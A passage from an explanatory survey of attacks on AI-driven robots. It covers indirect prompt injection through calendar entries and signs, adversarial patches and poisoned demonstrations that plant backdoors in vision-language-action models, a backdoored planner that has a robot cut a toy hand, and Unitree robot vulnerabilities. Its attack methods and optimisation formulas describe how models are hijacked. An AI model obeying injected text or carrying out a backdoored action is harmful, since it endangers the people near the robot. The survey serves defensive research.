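4. The victim replies with something like "thanks", and Gemini uses the victim's own connection to Google Home to operate windows, a boiler or lights.

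The victim may never see the instructions, because the calendar list can hide them behind a "Show more" button. The same method also made Gemini delete calendar events and stream video from the victim's phone. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the attack depends on Gemini retrieving the invitation, which isn't guaranteed. MITRE classes the case as an exercise, meaning researchers carried it out, and gives no success rate.

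Although a house with motorised windows is hardly a robot, it uses the same arrangement as the Spot demonstration. A language model calls tools from a fixed list, and Gemini's list included opening a window. A planner that reads delivery notes, web pages or messages from other machines has the same weakness. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) covers a closely related attack route, the text that describes a robot's surroundings to its planner.

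### Why a robot can't simply ignore text

Much of the text around a robot is there to guide it. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign telling a car to turn right. The sign may direct the car around a roadblock, belong to a car park unrelated to the journey, or be an attacker's attempt to send the car off a cliff. The words are the same in each case, so the model needs other information to tell the cases apart.

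A robot that ignores all signs would be safe from injection but would drive into a roadblock. GPT-5 came close to ignoring all text in the tests by Chang and colleagues. It followed none of the misleading texts and only 4% of the helpful ones, such as a warning not to alter a protected image. Burbano and colleagues mention road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs, which self-driving cars already struggle to understand.

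Some of the most effective signs make false statements instead of giving instructions, so they could mislead even a robot that never follows instructions on signs. CHAI's tracking attack put a police force's name on an ordinary car, and its landing sign described a dangerous roof as safe.

### Filtering, marking and confirmation

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple defences on the fruit-sorting task. The table shows how often the notes still succeeded.

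| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore instructions in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ask the same model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Cover all text before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text worked perfectly, and the robot sorted fruit as well as before. But sorting fruit doesn't require reading, and the researchers acknowledge that the same filter could disable a robot that has to read warehouse shelves or medicine labels. They also used clear printed notes in a fixed place, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could write something the filter misses but the model can still read.

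Telling the model to ignore instructions was less reliable. When the operator had stated the full sorting rule, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time. One was a claim that the blue basket was out of service, which describes the scene and is arguably not an instruction.

**Marking the source of each input** would let a robot tell its operator's words from a stranger's. This is fairly easy for typed requests and calendar entries, because the software knows where they came from, but much harder for a sign. Burbano and colleagues note that authentication assumes a known group of trusted people, such as a household, and that a public street has no such group.

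Even when a robot can identify the source of a text, it still has to judge whether to follow it. Chang and colleagues used one model to list the text in a scene and another to judge whether the robot should follow it. With both steps, six of the seven planning models followed at least 90% of helpful texts and no more than 3.3% of misleading ones. With the list alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 36% of misleading texts, up from 5.5%, apparently because listing the texts made them more influential.

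The judging model cannot easily detect an attack that imitates a genuine warning. One of the study's helpful notices says that a microwave is out of use. Anyone could put the same notice on a working microwave, and the judging model could not identify it as false from the wording. A signed list of permitted actions, like the one in AuthGuard-R, would limit the damage, but a false notice could still make the robot choose the wrong action from the list.

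**Asking a person to confirm** an action can stop an attack if the person understands the request. ATLAS includes several cases involving software assistants. In one, a web page contained instructions for the programming assistant Cursor to send out files containing login details. Cursor asked the user first, so the user could refuse. In another, a researcher published a booby-trapped add-on for an assistant. The assistant asked before running the add-on's command, but the command used a web address that looked like the add-on store's, and 16 people ran the add-on within eight hours. In a third, an attack switched off the confirmation setting before running anything.

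Confirmation also takes time. A drone making an emergency landing may not be able to wait for it, and a sorting arm that asked about every label would be of little use. MITRE recommends approval for consequential actions. That would suit opening a window while nobody is home, but a car at a crossing would need approval every time it moved, because every decision to move there is consequential.

### Classification in NIST and MITRE ATLAS

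NIST treats indirect prompt injection as a separate class of attack on generative AI and divides it by whether the attacker compromises availability, integrity or privacy. Most of the attacks above compromise integrity.

ATLAS has a technique called Indirect, under LLM Prompt Injection, which covers instructions that reach a model through a separate data channel. Its examples are text or multimedia from databases and websites. A robot's camera is also a separate data channel, so instructions on a street sign fit the definition, although someone reading the examples might not think of a sign. Classifying the attack under Physical Environment Access as well records how the sign got there.

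| Attack | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sign that orders a robot to move | Indirect prompt injection | Physical Environment Access; Indirect |
| Calendar entry that opens a window | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect; Triggered; AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| False name on an ordinary car | Between evasion and indirect prompt injection | Physical Environment Access; Evade AI Model |
| False notice that equipment is out of use | Indirect prompt injection only in a loose sense | Physical Environment Access; Indirect in a loose sense |

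ATLAS has a related technique, called Triggered, for instructions that wait for an event, such as the victim's "thanks". Liu and colleagues distinguish misreading a sign from wrongly obeying it. This distinction works well for orders but less well for the police car, where the model read the name correctly and had no order to obey. The model mistakenly accepted the name as proof of what the car was, as a person might have done.

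## Attacks on models that turn images and words into motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually moves the robot without first producing a plan that anyone could check. An attacker can change what the cameras see while the robot is working, or tamper with the training data or model file months earlier and wait for a chosen object or word to appear.

### How a VLA chooses a movement

In its simplest form, a VLA is a function

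*a* = *f*(*v*, *l*)

where *v* is the camera images, *l* is the instruction and *a* is the next movement. *BadVLA* (2025), a study of hidden behaviour in these models, describes the movement of a typical robot arm with seven numbers:

*a* = (Δ*x*, Δ*y*, Δ*z*, Δ*α*, Δ*β*, Δ*γ*, *g*)

The first three move the gripper through space, the next three rotate it, and *g* opens or closes it.

OpenVLA, a public model, chooses each number in a movement from 256 possible values, or bins. It was built from a language model and picks these values the same way a language model picks each word from a list of tokens. If the values run from −1 to 1, each bin is 2 / 256, or about 0.008, wide.

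Suppose a value of 1 moves the gripper 5 centimetres. If the model picks the bin next to the correct one, the gripper is about 0.4 millimetres off, which rarely matters. If the correct bin is at one end of the range and the model picks the bin at the other end, the gripper is almost 10 centimetres off. Both errors are a single wrong token, and the usual training score for tokens penalises them equally. An attacker therefore may not need to change the image more to cause a larger error in the movement.

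Other models, such as OpenVLA-OFT and π0, output the numbers directly. π0 uses a method called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth movement. An attacker has no single token to flip in these models, so they have to push the numbers in the direction they want. These models also tend to output several movements at once, and FastWAM outputs 32. If a robot completes many of them before taking a new image, a misleading image has more time to do damage.

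### Attacks while the robot is working

Attackers optimise images against a VLA much as they optimise a sticker against a sign reader, but their target is a movement instead of a label. The calculation depends on what they want the robot to do:

- any wrong movement: choose *p* to maximise E[ | *f*(*v* ⊕ *p*, *l*) − *a* | ]
- a chosen movement: choose *p* to minimise E[ −log Pr( *t* | *v* ⊕ *p*, *l* ) ]
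- no movement: choose *v*′ to minimise max over *l*′ of *L*( *f*(*v*′, *l*′), freeze )

Here *p* is a patch, ⊕ places it in the image, *a* is the correct movement, *t* is the attacker's chosen movement, and Pr is the probability that the model outputs *t*. In the freezing attack, *v*′ is an altered camera image and *l*′ is any of several wordings of the instruction. *L* measures how far the model is from outputting a token that keeps the robot still.

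Patches that aim for any wrong movement seem to work partly by disrupting how the model represents the robot. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) found that a model's visual features at the location of such a patch strongly resembled those of a robot, an effect it calls a "phantom robot".

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to stop robots completely. They knew the model's weights but not what the user would ask for, so they optimised each image against many possible instructions, swapping in synonyms to find the wordings that best resisted freezing. They changed no pixel by more than 4 of the 255 brightness steps. In simulated tasks, the images froze OpenVLA 95.4% of the time, SpatialVLA 73.3% and π0 59.8%. The original π0 has no token that ends a movement, so the team presumably used a version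 that outputs tokens.

For OpenVLA, most of the improvement came from optimising the image against several instructions instead of one, which raised the attack's success rate from 17.0% to 92.0%. The search for resistant wordings added little.

A frozen robot can look as if it is on standby or has finished its task. Its camera also stays still, so the altered image still matches the scene. But the attack changes pixels all over the image, which a sticker can't do, so the attacker needs access to the data between the camera and the model. Someone with that access could often stop the robot more simply.

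Printed patches and objects need no such access. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports patches that make a robot fail its task, including some designed without the model's weights. A printed patch interrupted a real Franka arm, a common research robot, as it was putting bread in a basket. The arm moved as the attacker had chosen, then stayed still until someone removed the patch. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues instead placed a patterned sphere in view, which cut the success rates of π0 and another VLA, RDT, by 31.2% to 39.9% on average.

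Redirecting a robot to a different object is harder than making it fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a printed patch on a wall that made a small real arm pick up a watch when it was told to pick up a toy bee. The software updated the patch as a simulated arm went off course, so the patch also suited the views the arm would have after the attack began.

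Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested whether a patch made for one model works on others. They designed a 25-centimetre square on FastWAM and placed it under an object that the robot had to handle. By moving the same square under a different object, an attacker could choose which part of the task to disrupt. The calculation maximises

1 − cos( *h*ₚ, *h* )

where *h* and *h*ₚ are the numbers inside the model just before it produces a movement, without and with the patch. It doesn't specify a wrong movement, which probably helps the patch work on models that move differently.

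The table compares each attack with a control or an earlier method where the study has one.

| Study | Model and setting | Attacker's access | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulated tasks | Weights and digital image | Robot froze in 95% of cases | 8% with random noise |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | OpenVLA, simulator | Weights | Task failed in 100% | 40% with a harmless patch |
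| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | OpenVLA, simulator | Black-box | Task failed in 86% | 40% with a harmless patch |
| Liu and colleagues (patch study) | FastWAM, simulator | Weights | Task failed in 68% | 38% with a random patch |
| Liu and colleagues (patch study) | LaWAM, simulator | None; patch made on FastWAM | Task failed in 63% | 8% with a random patch |
| *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks* | GR00T policy, real arm | Patch made for this setup | Wrong object in 8 of 15 trials | 4 of 15 with an earlier method |

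The controls matter because almost any large, unfamiliar pattern can disturb a VLA. A random square made FastWAM fail 38% of the time, compared with about 5% with no patch, so much of the attack's effect on that model didn't depend on optimising the pattern. The random square had little effect on LaWAM, so the LaWAM result is better evidence that a designed pattern transfers. The four-trial difference on the real arm could easily be due to chance.

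Redirection attacks transferred much less well. The patches from the study of the toy bee and the watch succeeded at most 12% of the time on other versions of a model called InstructVLA. An attacker without access to a robot's model can apparently expect to make the robot fail, but not to choose what it does instead.

### Hidden behaviour from poisoned demonstrations

Most VLAs learn from demonstrations. An operator steers an arm through a task while a computer records the images, the instruction and the movements, and the model learns to imitate the recordings. An attacker can add recordings in which a trigger appears together with a movement of the attacker's choice. Training then fits both kinds of recording:

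choose *θ* to minimise E[ *L*( *f*(*v*, *l*), *a* ) ] + *λ* E[ *L*( *f*(*v*′, *l*′), *t* ) ]

- *θ* is the model's weights
- *v*, *l* and *a* come from normal recordings
- *v*′ and *l*′ include the trigger, which may be an object or a word
- *t* is the attacker's movement, and *λ* is the weight of the poisoned recordings

A large model can satisfy both parts because the trigger shows which one applies. The result is a backdoor, which ordinary tests won't reveal unless they happen to include the trigger.

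*BadVLA* assumes a more powerful attacker, such as a company hired to train a robot maker's model. The attacker first trains the vision part to produce very different internal numbers when the trigger appears. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the numbers for images with and without the trigger fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The attacker then trains the rest of the model only on normal data, so it never learns to handle the unfamiliar numbers, and the arm drifts off course when the trigger appears. In simulation, the triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick.

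The same study also tried ordinary data poisoning, but the resulting model failed every task even without the trigger. This failure seems to come from how the researchers set up the comparison, because later teams made data poisoning work with very few recordings.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested an attacker who can only add recordings to the training data. They trained smolVLA, a small public model, to place a Lego brick on a black square with a low-cost SO-101 arm. Three poisoned recordings among 320 normal ones were enough to make the model respond to a trigger word. When the instruction contained that word, the arm locked into a fixed pose and failed all 90 trials. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, as it had before the poisoning.

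A single poisoned recording cut success with the trigger word to 6.7%. But the word was unusual enough to disrupt the clean model too, which succeeded 27.8% of the time when the word was present. The recording therefore caused a drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, not from 50%.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot arm put a trigger object, such as a cup, on a plate whenever the object was on the table, regardless of what the user had asked for. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, the arm did this in 78.2% of simulated trials across four models, compared with 15.5% for the better of two earlier methods. With the earlier methods, the arm still nearly always reached for the object, but it usually failed to place it properly. OpenVLA, which outputs tokens, was about as vulnerable as the three models that output continuous movements.

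The 1% figure makes the attack look easier than it is. The team also used the model's weights to optimise the object's texture, size and position, and trained separate parts of the network on normal and poisoned recordings, then merged the parts. In one set of tasks, the full method succeeded 86.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% with ordinary training and 20.4% with an unoptimised object. Someone who can only upload recordings doesn't control the training, so they couldn't use the full method.

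*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a backdoor to force a single action, such as opening the gripper, rather than a whole task. *State Backdoor* (2026) hides the trigger in the robot's own state, so an inspector who looked only for suspicious objects in the images would miss it.

### The robot that cut a toy hand

In October 2026, Koetsier reported in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* that researchers at the IROS robotics conference had shown a robot attacking a mock hand with a knife after a one-word trigger. The experiment comes from *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025). The robot was a single UR5e arm on a wheeled base, not a humanoid, and the knife and hand were toys. It ran on a language-model planner rather than a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

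The attackers targeted the planner's soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that adapts the large language model to one robot's job. They didn't change the model itself, which was hosted on a server. They poisoned 10% of the data used to train the soft prompt. When a request to serve an apple ended with a nonsense trigger word, the planner had the robot put the apple on a cutting board, pick up the knife and cut the hand.

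Under the attack, seven language models wrote the harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of tests with a trigger. Koetsier wrongly describes this as a success rate near 100% "across various robot models". The team demonstrated the attack on a physical robot but gives no success rate for the robot.

The attacker also has to get the trigger word into a request. A common word would make this easier, but an innocent user might then set off the attack and expose it. With ten hand-picked triggers, unrelated words also produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. Optimising the triggers cut this to 2.5%.

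The backdoor barely affected average performance on normal requests, but it greatly changed performance on some tasks. With Llama-2-7B as the planner, the robot completed 68.8% of simulated household tasks before the attack and 70.7% after it. Its success rate at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success rate at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A user who had tested the planner before and after the attack might have noticed the changes.

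The plan also required the robot to accept a hand as something to cut. A check outside the language model could have rejected that step, whatever caused it.

### Shared datasets and tampered models

Few robot makers collect all their own training data or build a model from scratch, so one attacker can reach many robots through a shared file. Bühler and Schutera point to LeRobot, a public platform for robot learning whose community data consisted of 481 datasets with about 22,900 recordings. In their own experiment, poisoning 1% of the recordings disabled a robot arm. To reach that share on LeRobot, an attacker would need to contribute about 230 recordings, although nobody has shown that 1% would be enough at that scale.

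Some poisoned recordings are easier to find than others. Bühler and Schutera made theirs by repeating one frame for the whole recording, so a simple search for recordings without motion would catch them. Huang and colleagues' recordings show an arm picking up a cup and placing it on a plate, which looks like normal work. To catch these, an inspector would have to notice that the instruction asked for something else.

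An attacker can also publish a model that contains a backdoor. Most users then fine-tune the model, training it further on their own recordings, which could overwrite the backdoor. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of a VLA change during fine-tuning. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce movements. The researchers therefore put their backdoor only in the image and language parts.

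To measure the result, Zhou and colleagues used the same formula as *BadVLA*:

attack success = (1 − *s*ₜ / *n*ₜ) × *s* / *n*

Here *s* and *n* are the task success rates of the tampered and normal models without the trigger, and *s*ₜ and *n*ₜ are their success rates with it. The result can't exceed 100%. A backdoor scores well only if the robot fails with the trigger and works normally without it.

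After users fine-tuned OpenVLA on clean data, the backdoor scored 95.3% in simulation, compared with 42.2% for a backdoor in every part of the model and 10.8% for one only in the parts that change most. Where the attacker puts the backdoor seems to matter more than whether the user fine-tunes.

Results conflict on whether BadVLA's own backdoor survives further training. In the BadVLA paper, it still scored more than 90% on average after further training on other tasks, but in tests by Zhou and colleagues its score fell to 31.7%. Zhou and colleagues argue that the method assumes the attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning. The backdoor's location can't fully explain the difference, because BadVLA also puts it in the vision part, which fine-tuning changes little.

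Model files in some formats can run hidden code when someone loads them, which lets an attacker take control of the computer without poisoning the model's training.

### From simulation to real arms

The table lists the main backdoors with their triggers. "Own task" means the one the user asked for.

| Study and setting | Share of data poisoned | Trigger | With the trigger | Own task without it |
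|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, simulator | Attacker runs the training | Pixel block, mug or stick | Own task succeeds in 0–5% | 93–100% |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulator | Attacker publishes the model | Object such as a blue mug | Own task succeeds in 3% | 95% |
| Zhou and colleagues, real arm | Attacker publishes the model | Object such as a blue mug | Own task succeeds in 5% | 28% |
| Bühler and Schutera, real arm | 0.3% | Word | Own task succeeds in 7% | About 50% |
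| Bühler and Schutera, real arm | 0.9% | Word | Own task succeeds in 0% | About 50% |
| Huang and colleagues, simulator | 1% | Optimised object | Attacker's task succeeds in 78% | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm | 1% | Blue cup | Attacker's task succeeds in 58% | 60% |
| Al Nahian and colleagues, written plans | 10% | Word | Harmful plan in 97–100% | Normal plan in 99–100% |

Backdoors work on real robot arms, but a high attack success rate can be misleading when the arm often fails even without an attack. Zhou and colleagues report 79.8% attack success on a real Franka arm. That arm completed only 28% of its tasks without the trigger and 5% with it, so the trigger caused about 23 more failures per 100 attempts.

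The same caution applies to the real-arm trials by Huang and colleagues. The arm failed its own task in 72 of 80 trials with the cup on the table, but it also failed in 32 of 80 without the cup. It completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials, which is better evidence that the attack worked because this is very unlikely to happen by accident.

With π0.5, the model Huang and colleagues used on the real arm, the attack succeeded 80% of the time in simulation and 58% in reality. Success at ordinary tasks fell further, from 93% to 60%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the attack seems to have failed more often in reality mainly for the same reasons that ordinary tasks did. A more capable robot would probably also carry out the attacker's task more reliably.

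Three other attacks also succeeded less often on real hardware than in simulation. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports tests of them against a token-based version of π0 on a Franka arm. One backdoor made the arm complete the attacker's task, such as throwing fried chicken in the bin, in 50% of trials. Another backdoor succeeded in 20%, and a run-time attack in 42.5%.

These real-world tests all used robot arms at a table or bench. None involved a humanoid or a commercial product in use, and Huang and colleagues did not test their backdoor in unfamiliar rooms.

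### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defences either degrade the camera image to try to destroy the trigger or train the model further on clean data. The attack rates below are based on different definitions of success, so rows are comparable only within the same study.

| Study and defence | Normal success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: none | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Blur the image | 91.0% | 72.6% |
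| Compress the image | 92.4% | 75.2% |
| Train on clean data for 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues: none | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Compress the image heavily | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| Reset 20% of the model's modules | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| *BadVLA*: none | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| Compress the image heavily | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| Add noise to the image | 91.3% | 94.1% |

None of these defences comes close to removing a backdoor. Blur and compression can destroy a delicate pixel pattern, but a mug is still recognisable in a blurred picture. The small reductions in attack success may also come partly from the robot getting worse at every task, including the attacker's.

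Because triggers are rare, blurring disrupts many normal tasks for little protection. If the trigger appears in one task in 1,000, then at the rates Huang and colleagues measured, blurring would make the robot fail about 42 more of the 999 normal tasks. In the one task with the trigger, it would lower the chance of a hijack from 86% to 73%.

The study that identified the phantom robot proposes comparing the camera image with the arm's joint sensors. This should help against patches that imitate a robot, because a patch can make the model locate the arm in the wrong place but can't change the joint angles. It probably wouldn't detect a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary mug. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes defending against backdoors while the robot is running, because users can't audit how a model was made.

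Testing a model before use is unlikely to reveal a well-made backdoor. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, the backdoored model completed 48 of 80 normal tasks and a clean one completed 50, too small a difference for a buyer to tell them apart. A digital signature would show that nobody had changed the file since its publisher signed it, but it wouldn't help if the publisher had trained the model on poisoned recordings.

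A robot maker can still vet the recordings themselves by tracking who contributed each one, checking that the movement matches the instruction, and giving less trust to unknown contributors. Bühler and Schutera recommend treating the origin of data as a major security concern, but none of these studies measured how many poisoned recordings such checks would catch. Liu and colleagues found that the 61 defences they surveyed focus on monitoring and correcting the robot's actions. Such monitoring could limit the damage from a backdoor without detecting the backdoor itself.

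### Classification in NIST and MITRE ATLAS

NIST and MITRE ATLAS both separate attacks on a finished model from attacks on its training. NIST has classes for evasion and poisoning, and a separate class for supply-chain attacks on generative AI. A single backdoor can involve several ATLAS techniques.

| Attack | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Run time** | | |
| Patch or object that causes a wrong movement | Evasion | Craft Adversarial Data; Physical Environment Access; Evade AI Model |
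| Altered image that freezes the robot | Evasion by method; loss of availability by effect | Craft Adversarial Data; Evade AI Model |
| **Poisoning** | | |
| Poisoned demonstrations that plant a trigger | Backdoor poisoning | Poison Training Data |
| Contractor who plants a backdoor during training | Model poisoning | Manipulate AI Model |
| **Supply chain** | | |
| Poisoned recordings on a public platform | Supply-chain attack through data poisoning | Publish Poisoned Datasets; AI Supply Chain Compromise |
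| Tampered model that others fine-tune | Supply-chain attack through model poisoning | Publish Poisoned Models; AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| Model file that runs hidden code | An ordinary software attack | Unsafe AI Artifacts |

ATLAS also has a technique called Insert Backdoor Trigger, in which the attacker shows the trigger to the finished robot. Liu and colleagues count a backdoor planted during training as a supply-chain attack, even if the trigger is an object in front of the camera.

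An investigator may know only that a robot failed when a mug was on the table. The mug could be an adversarial object that makes any copy of the model fail, or it could be the trigger for a backdoor in this robot's copy. To find out which, the investigator could test a clean copy of the model, if one exists, on the same scene. If the clean copy also fails, the attack is probably evasion. If only the robot's copy fails, the maker should suspect a backdoor and replace the model, because removing the mug would leave the backdoor in place.

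## Flaws in robot software, wireless links and cloud accounts

An attacker who can log in to a robot's computer can command the motors directly, switch off safety checks or replace the model file. The flaws that give attackers this access are mostly ordinary software faults, such as a missing password or a key that every unit shares, and they would be just as serious in a robot without AI. Researchers register many of them as CVEs, which are public identifiers for individual software vulnerabilities.

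### How a robot's programs find each other

Programs on a robot that runs ROS 2 find each other over the local network, without a central directory. When a program starts, DDS, the messaging standard ROS 2 uses, announces it to the network along with a domain number, which is 0 by default. Other programs in the same domain answer, and each side lists the topics it publishes and those it wants to receive. Where a topic's name and data type match, the two programs connect and exchange messages directly. Engineers can therefore add a sensor or replace a computer without reconfiguring everything else.

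With authentication off, a program in effect accepts a message when

*d*′ = *d*, *T*′ = *T* and *y*′ = *y*

where *d*, *T* and *y* are the domain number, topic name and data type that the program expects, and *d*′, *T*′ and *y*′ are the sender's. None of the three is secret. The domain number stops two robots in one laboratory from mixing up their messages, but any device on the network can use the same number.

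The University of Southampton's *ROS control*, a guide to programming the Unitree Go2 robot dog, relies on this openness. A student connects a laptop to the robot's network, sets it to domain 0 and sees the robot's topics. An intruder on the same network would see them too. If the robot's software takes movement commands from a topic, it cannot distinguish the intruder's commands from the planner's. The intruder could also read the robot's sensor data, which travels the same way.

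### What SROS 2 adds

ROS 2 has an optional security extension, SROS 2, which is a set of tools for switching on and managing the security features of DDS. The robot's owner creates a signing key and uses it to issue each program with a certificate and a signed list of the topics that the program may publish or read. Programs check each other's certificates before they connect, and they can encrypt their messages. The rule for accepting a message gains two conditions:

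*V*(*k*) = 1 and *T* ∈ *P*(*k*)

Here *k* is the sender's certificate, *V* checks that the owner's key signed it, and *P* is the set of topics the sender may publish to. A camera program with a valid certificate could publish images but not motor commands, so an attacker who took over only the camera program couldn't use its certificate to drive the robot.

SROS 2 does nothing until someone turns it on, and the owner then has to issue and renew certificates for every program. In its permissive setting, a program that can't find its keys starts without protection. A robot may therefore have SROS 2 installed and still run some programs unprotected.

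*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that found weaknesses in SROS 2 itself. Deng and colleagues (2022) demonstrated flaws in its architecture. Sakib and colleagues used a supply-chain attack to steal a keystore, the folder that holds the keys and certificates, and showed that this could compromise the control of an autonomous vehicle. An attacker who has a program's private key and certificate passes both of the added checks.

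Even without these weaknesses, SROS 2 checks only who sent a message and on which topic. If a printed sign misled a planner into giving a dangerous command, SROS 2 would still deliver it, because the planner is allowed to give commands.

### The Go2 and its open topic

In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) recounts how he and fellow security researcher Ruikai Peng bought a Go2 and found a way to take control of it two days after it arrived in October 2025. The flaw is now tracked as CVE-2026-27509.

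The Go2 can store small programs and assign them to buttons on its handheld controller. It receives these programs as messages on a DDS topic. According to GCVE's public record of the flaw, *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026), the robot did not check who sent them. Anyone on its network could send a program, and when the owner pressed the assigned button, the robot ran the program as root, the account with unrestricted control of the operating system. The program stayed on the robot after a restart.

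The attack therefore needed access to the robot's network and a button press by someone else. The button press is a weak obstacle because owners press buttons in normal use, so the attacker could leave the program in place and wait. In the record, the flaw scores 8.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score covers loss of data and of control over the software. CVSS also has an optional field for harm to people, which is undefined in the record.

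Authentication would have kept strangers out, but the program that received the messages would still have run any code it received, with full privileges. The original attack failed on a newer consumer version, V1.1.11, because Unitree had stopped exposing the topics. On the same day, Laflamme and Peng reached the same vulnerable code by altering the action programs stored in Unitree's phone app, a flaw now registered as CVE-2026-27510. Turning on SROS 2 might not have stopped this second attack, because the altered program came through the owner's own app.

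Unitree released patches in V1.1.13 in February 2026 and tightened its review of the programs that users upload to its marketplace. Laflamme expects the open topic to remain in the EDU version, which Unitree sells for research and teaching, because of its buyers' requirements. Buyers who want to write their own control software need access to the robot's topics. Unitree could give them that access with certificates, but this would make set-up more complicated.

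Researchers continue to find serious flaws in the Go2. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes one from October, in versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, that lets an attacker inject operating-system commands. Its severity score is 9.4 out of 10, and OffSeq knew of no attacks that used it.

### The Unitree G1 in 2025

In September 2025 Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, published an audit of the G1, a humanoid robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). The audit combined reading the robot's software, watching it run and examining its encryption (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*).

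The most serious flaw was in the Wi-Fi set-up. An owner's phone sends the network name and password to the robot over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* explains that the robot did not filter what it received, so an attacker could send a command in place of a name or password, and the robot would run it as root. The robot encrypted this link, but every G1 had the same built-in key, as did other Unitree models, so anyone who extracted the key from one robot could use it on all of them.

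The audit also found that the G1 sent sensor data to outside servers at about 1.4 megabits per second in total and reconnected automatically if the link dropped. At that rate, a robot running all day would send roughly 15 gigabytes.

AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* credits Kevin Finisterre, Konstantin Severov and Andreas Makris, who also studied Yarbo's mowers, with finding the Bluetooth flaw. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. When AHA! published its notice, every Go2, G1, H1 and B2 with current firmware was still vulnerable. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researchers called the flaw wormable, meaning an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help.

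### UniBLEed, August 2026

By the following year, the G1 EDU had a more careful design. Its Bluetooth link required a key unique to each robot, and the robot shared that key only in an encrypted form that only Unitree's servers could decrypt. Laflamme spent about three months on the robot and still found two ways to gain root access. He published them on 27 August 2026 as UniBLEed.

One attack, CVE-2026-76639, starts from the robot's own network. The other, CVE-2026-76640, starts from Bluetooth range. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes at length from Laflamme's write-up, and the missing checks were these:

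| Part of the system | Missing check | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's file upload | Where the uploaded file would go | A file in a folder that another program trusts |
| Program that runs scripts | Who put the script there | Root access |
| Bluetooth set-up | Whether the device had paired with the robot | The robot's key, still encrypted |
| Unitree's cloud | Whether the account owned the robot | The decrypted key |
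| Wi-Fi set-up script | Whether the password contained settings of its own | A robot that joins the attacker's Wi-Fi |
| Bluetooth program | Whether the incoming data fitted the memory set aside for it | Root access |

The network attack uses the chatbot and script faults, and the Bluetooth attack uses the other four. However, Laflamme also used the network attack to find where the Bluetooth program was in memory. The operating system randomises that location to make such attacks harder.

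The flaw in Unitree's cloud service undermined more security work than the other flaws did. Unitree had given each robot its own key and protected it with sound encryption, but the cloud would decrypt any robot's key for anyone with a free Unitree account.

Laflamme demonstrated root access to the computer that controls the robot's motors, camera and speaker. He also lists likely ways an attacker could use that access, including spying on people, turning off collision detection and replacing the robot's onboard AI models.

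Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that the researcher reproduced the flaws on four robots with firmware versions between 1.4.5 and 1.5.2. Paganini writes that the attack works on any G1 within Bluetooth range, but The Hacker News notes that Unitree sells the G1 and G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in the ordinary G1.

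The evidence that an attack can spread between robots is also limited. Laflamme had one hacked G1 attack another in the same room, and tested no larger group. The test shows that a robot can carry out the whole attack by itself, but not how far a worm would spread. That would depend on how many vulnerable robots are within Bluetooth range of each other, so a worm could spread further in a warehouse with dozens of G1s than in a home with only one.

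Unitree fixed the cloud fault in July and early August 2026, before the write-up appeared, so the attack no longer works as Laflamme demonstrated it. An attacker now needs either a key obtained earlier or an account linked to the target robot. A company that registers all its robots to one account could still expose them all if that account's password leaks, unless it has updated their firmware.

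Reports on the firmware differ, largely because they were published at different times. On 28 August The Hacker News could find no confirmed fixed version. On 2 September Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the faults but had not said whether the public firmware included them. In December Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. That version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not tested it. Owners should probably install it but not assume that it fixes every fault.

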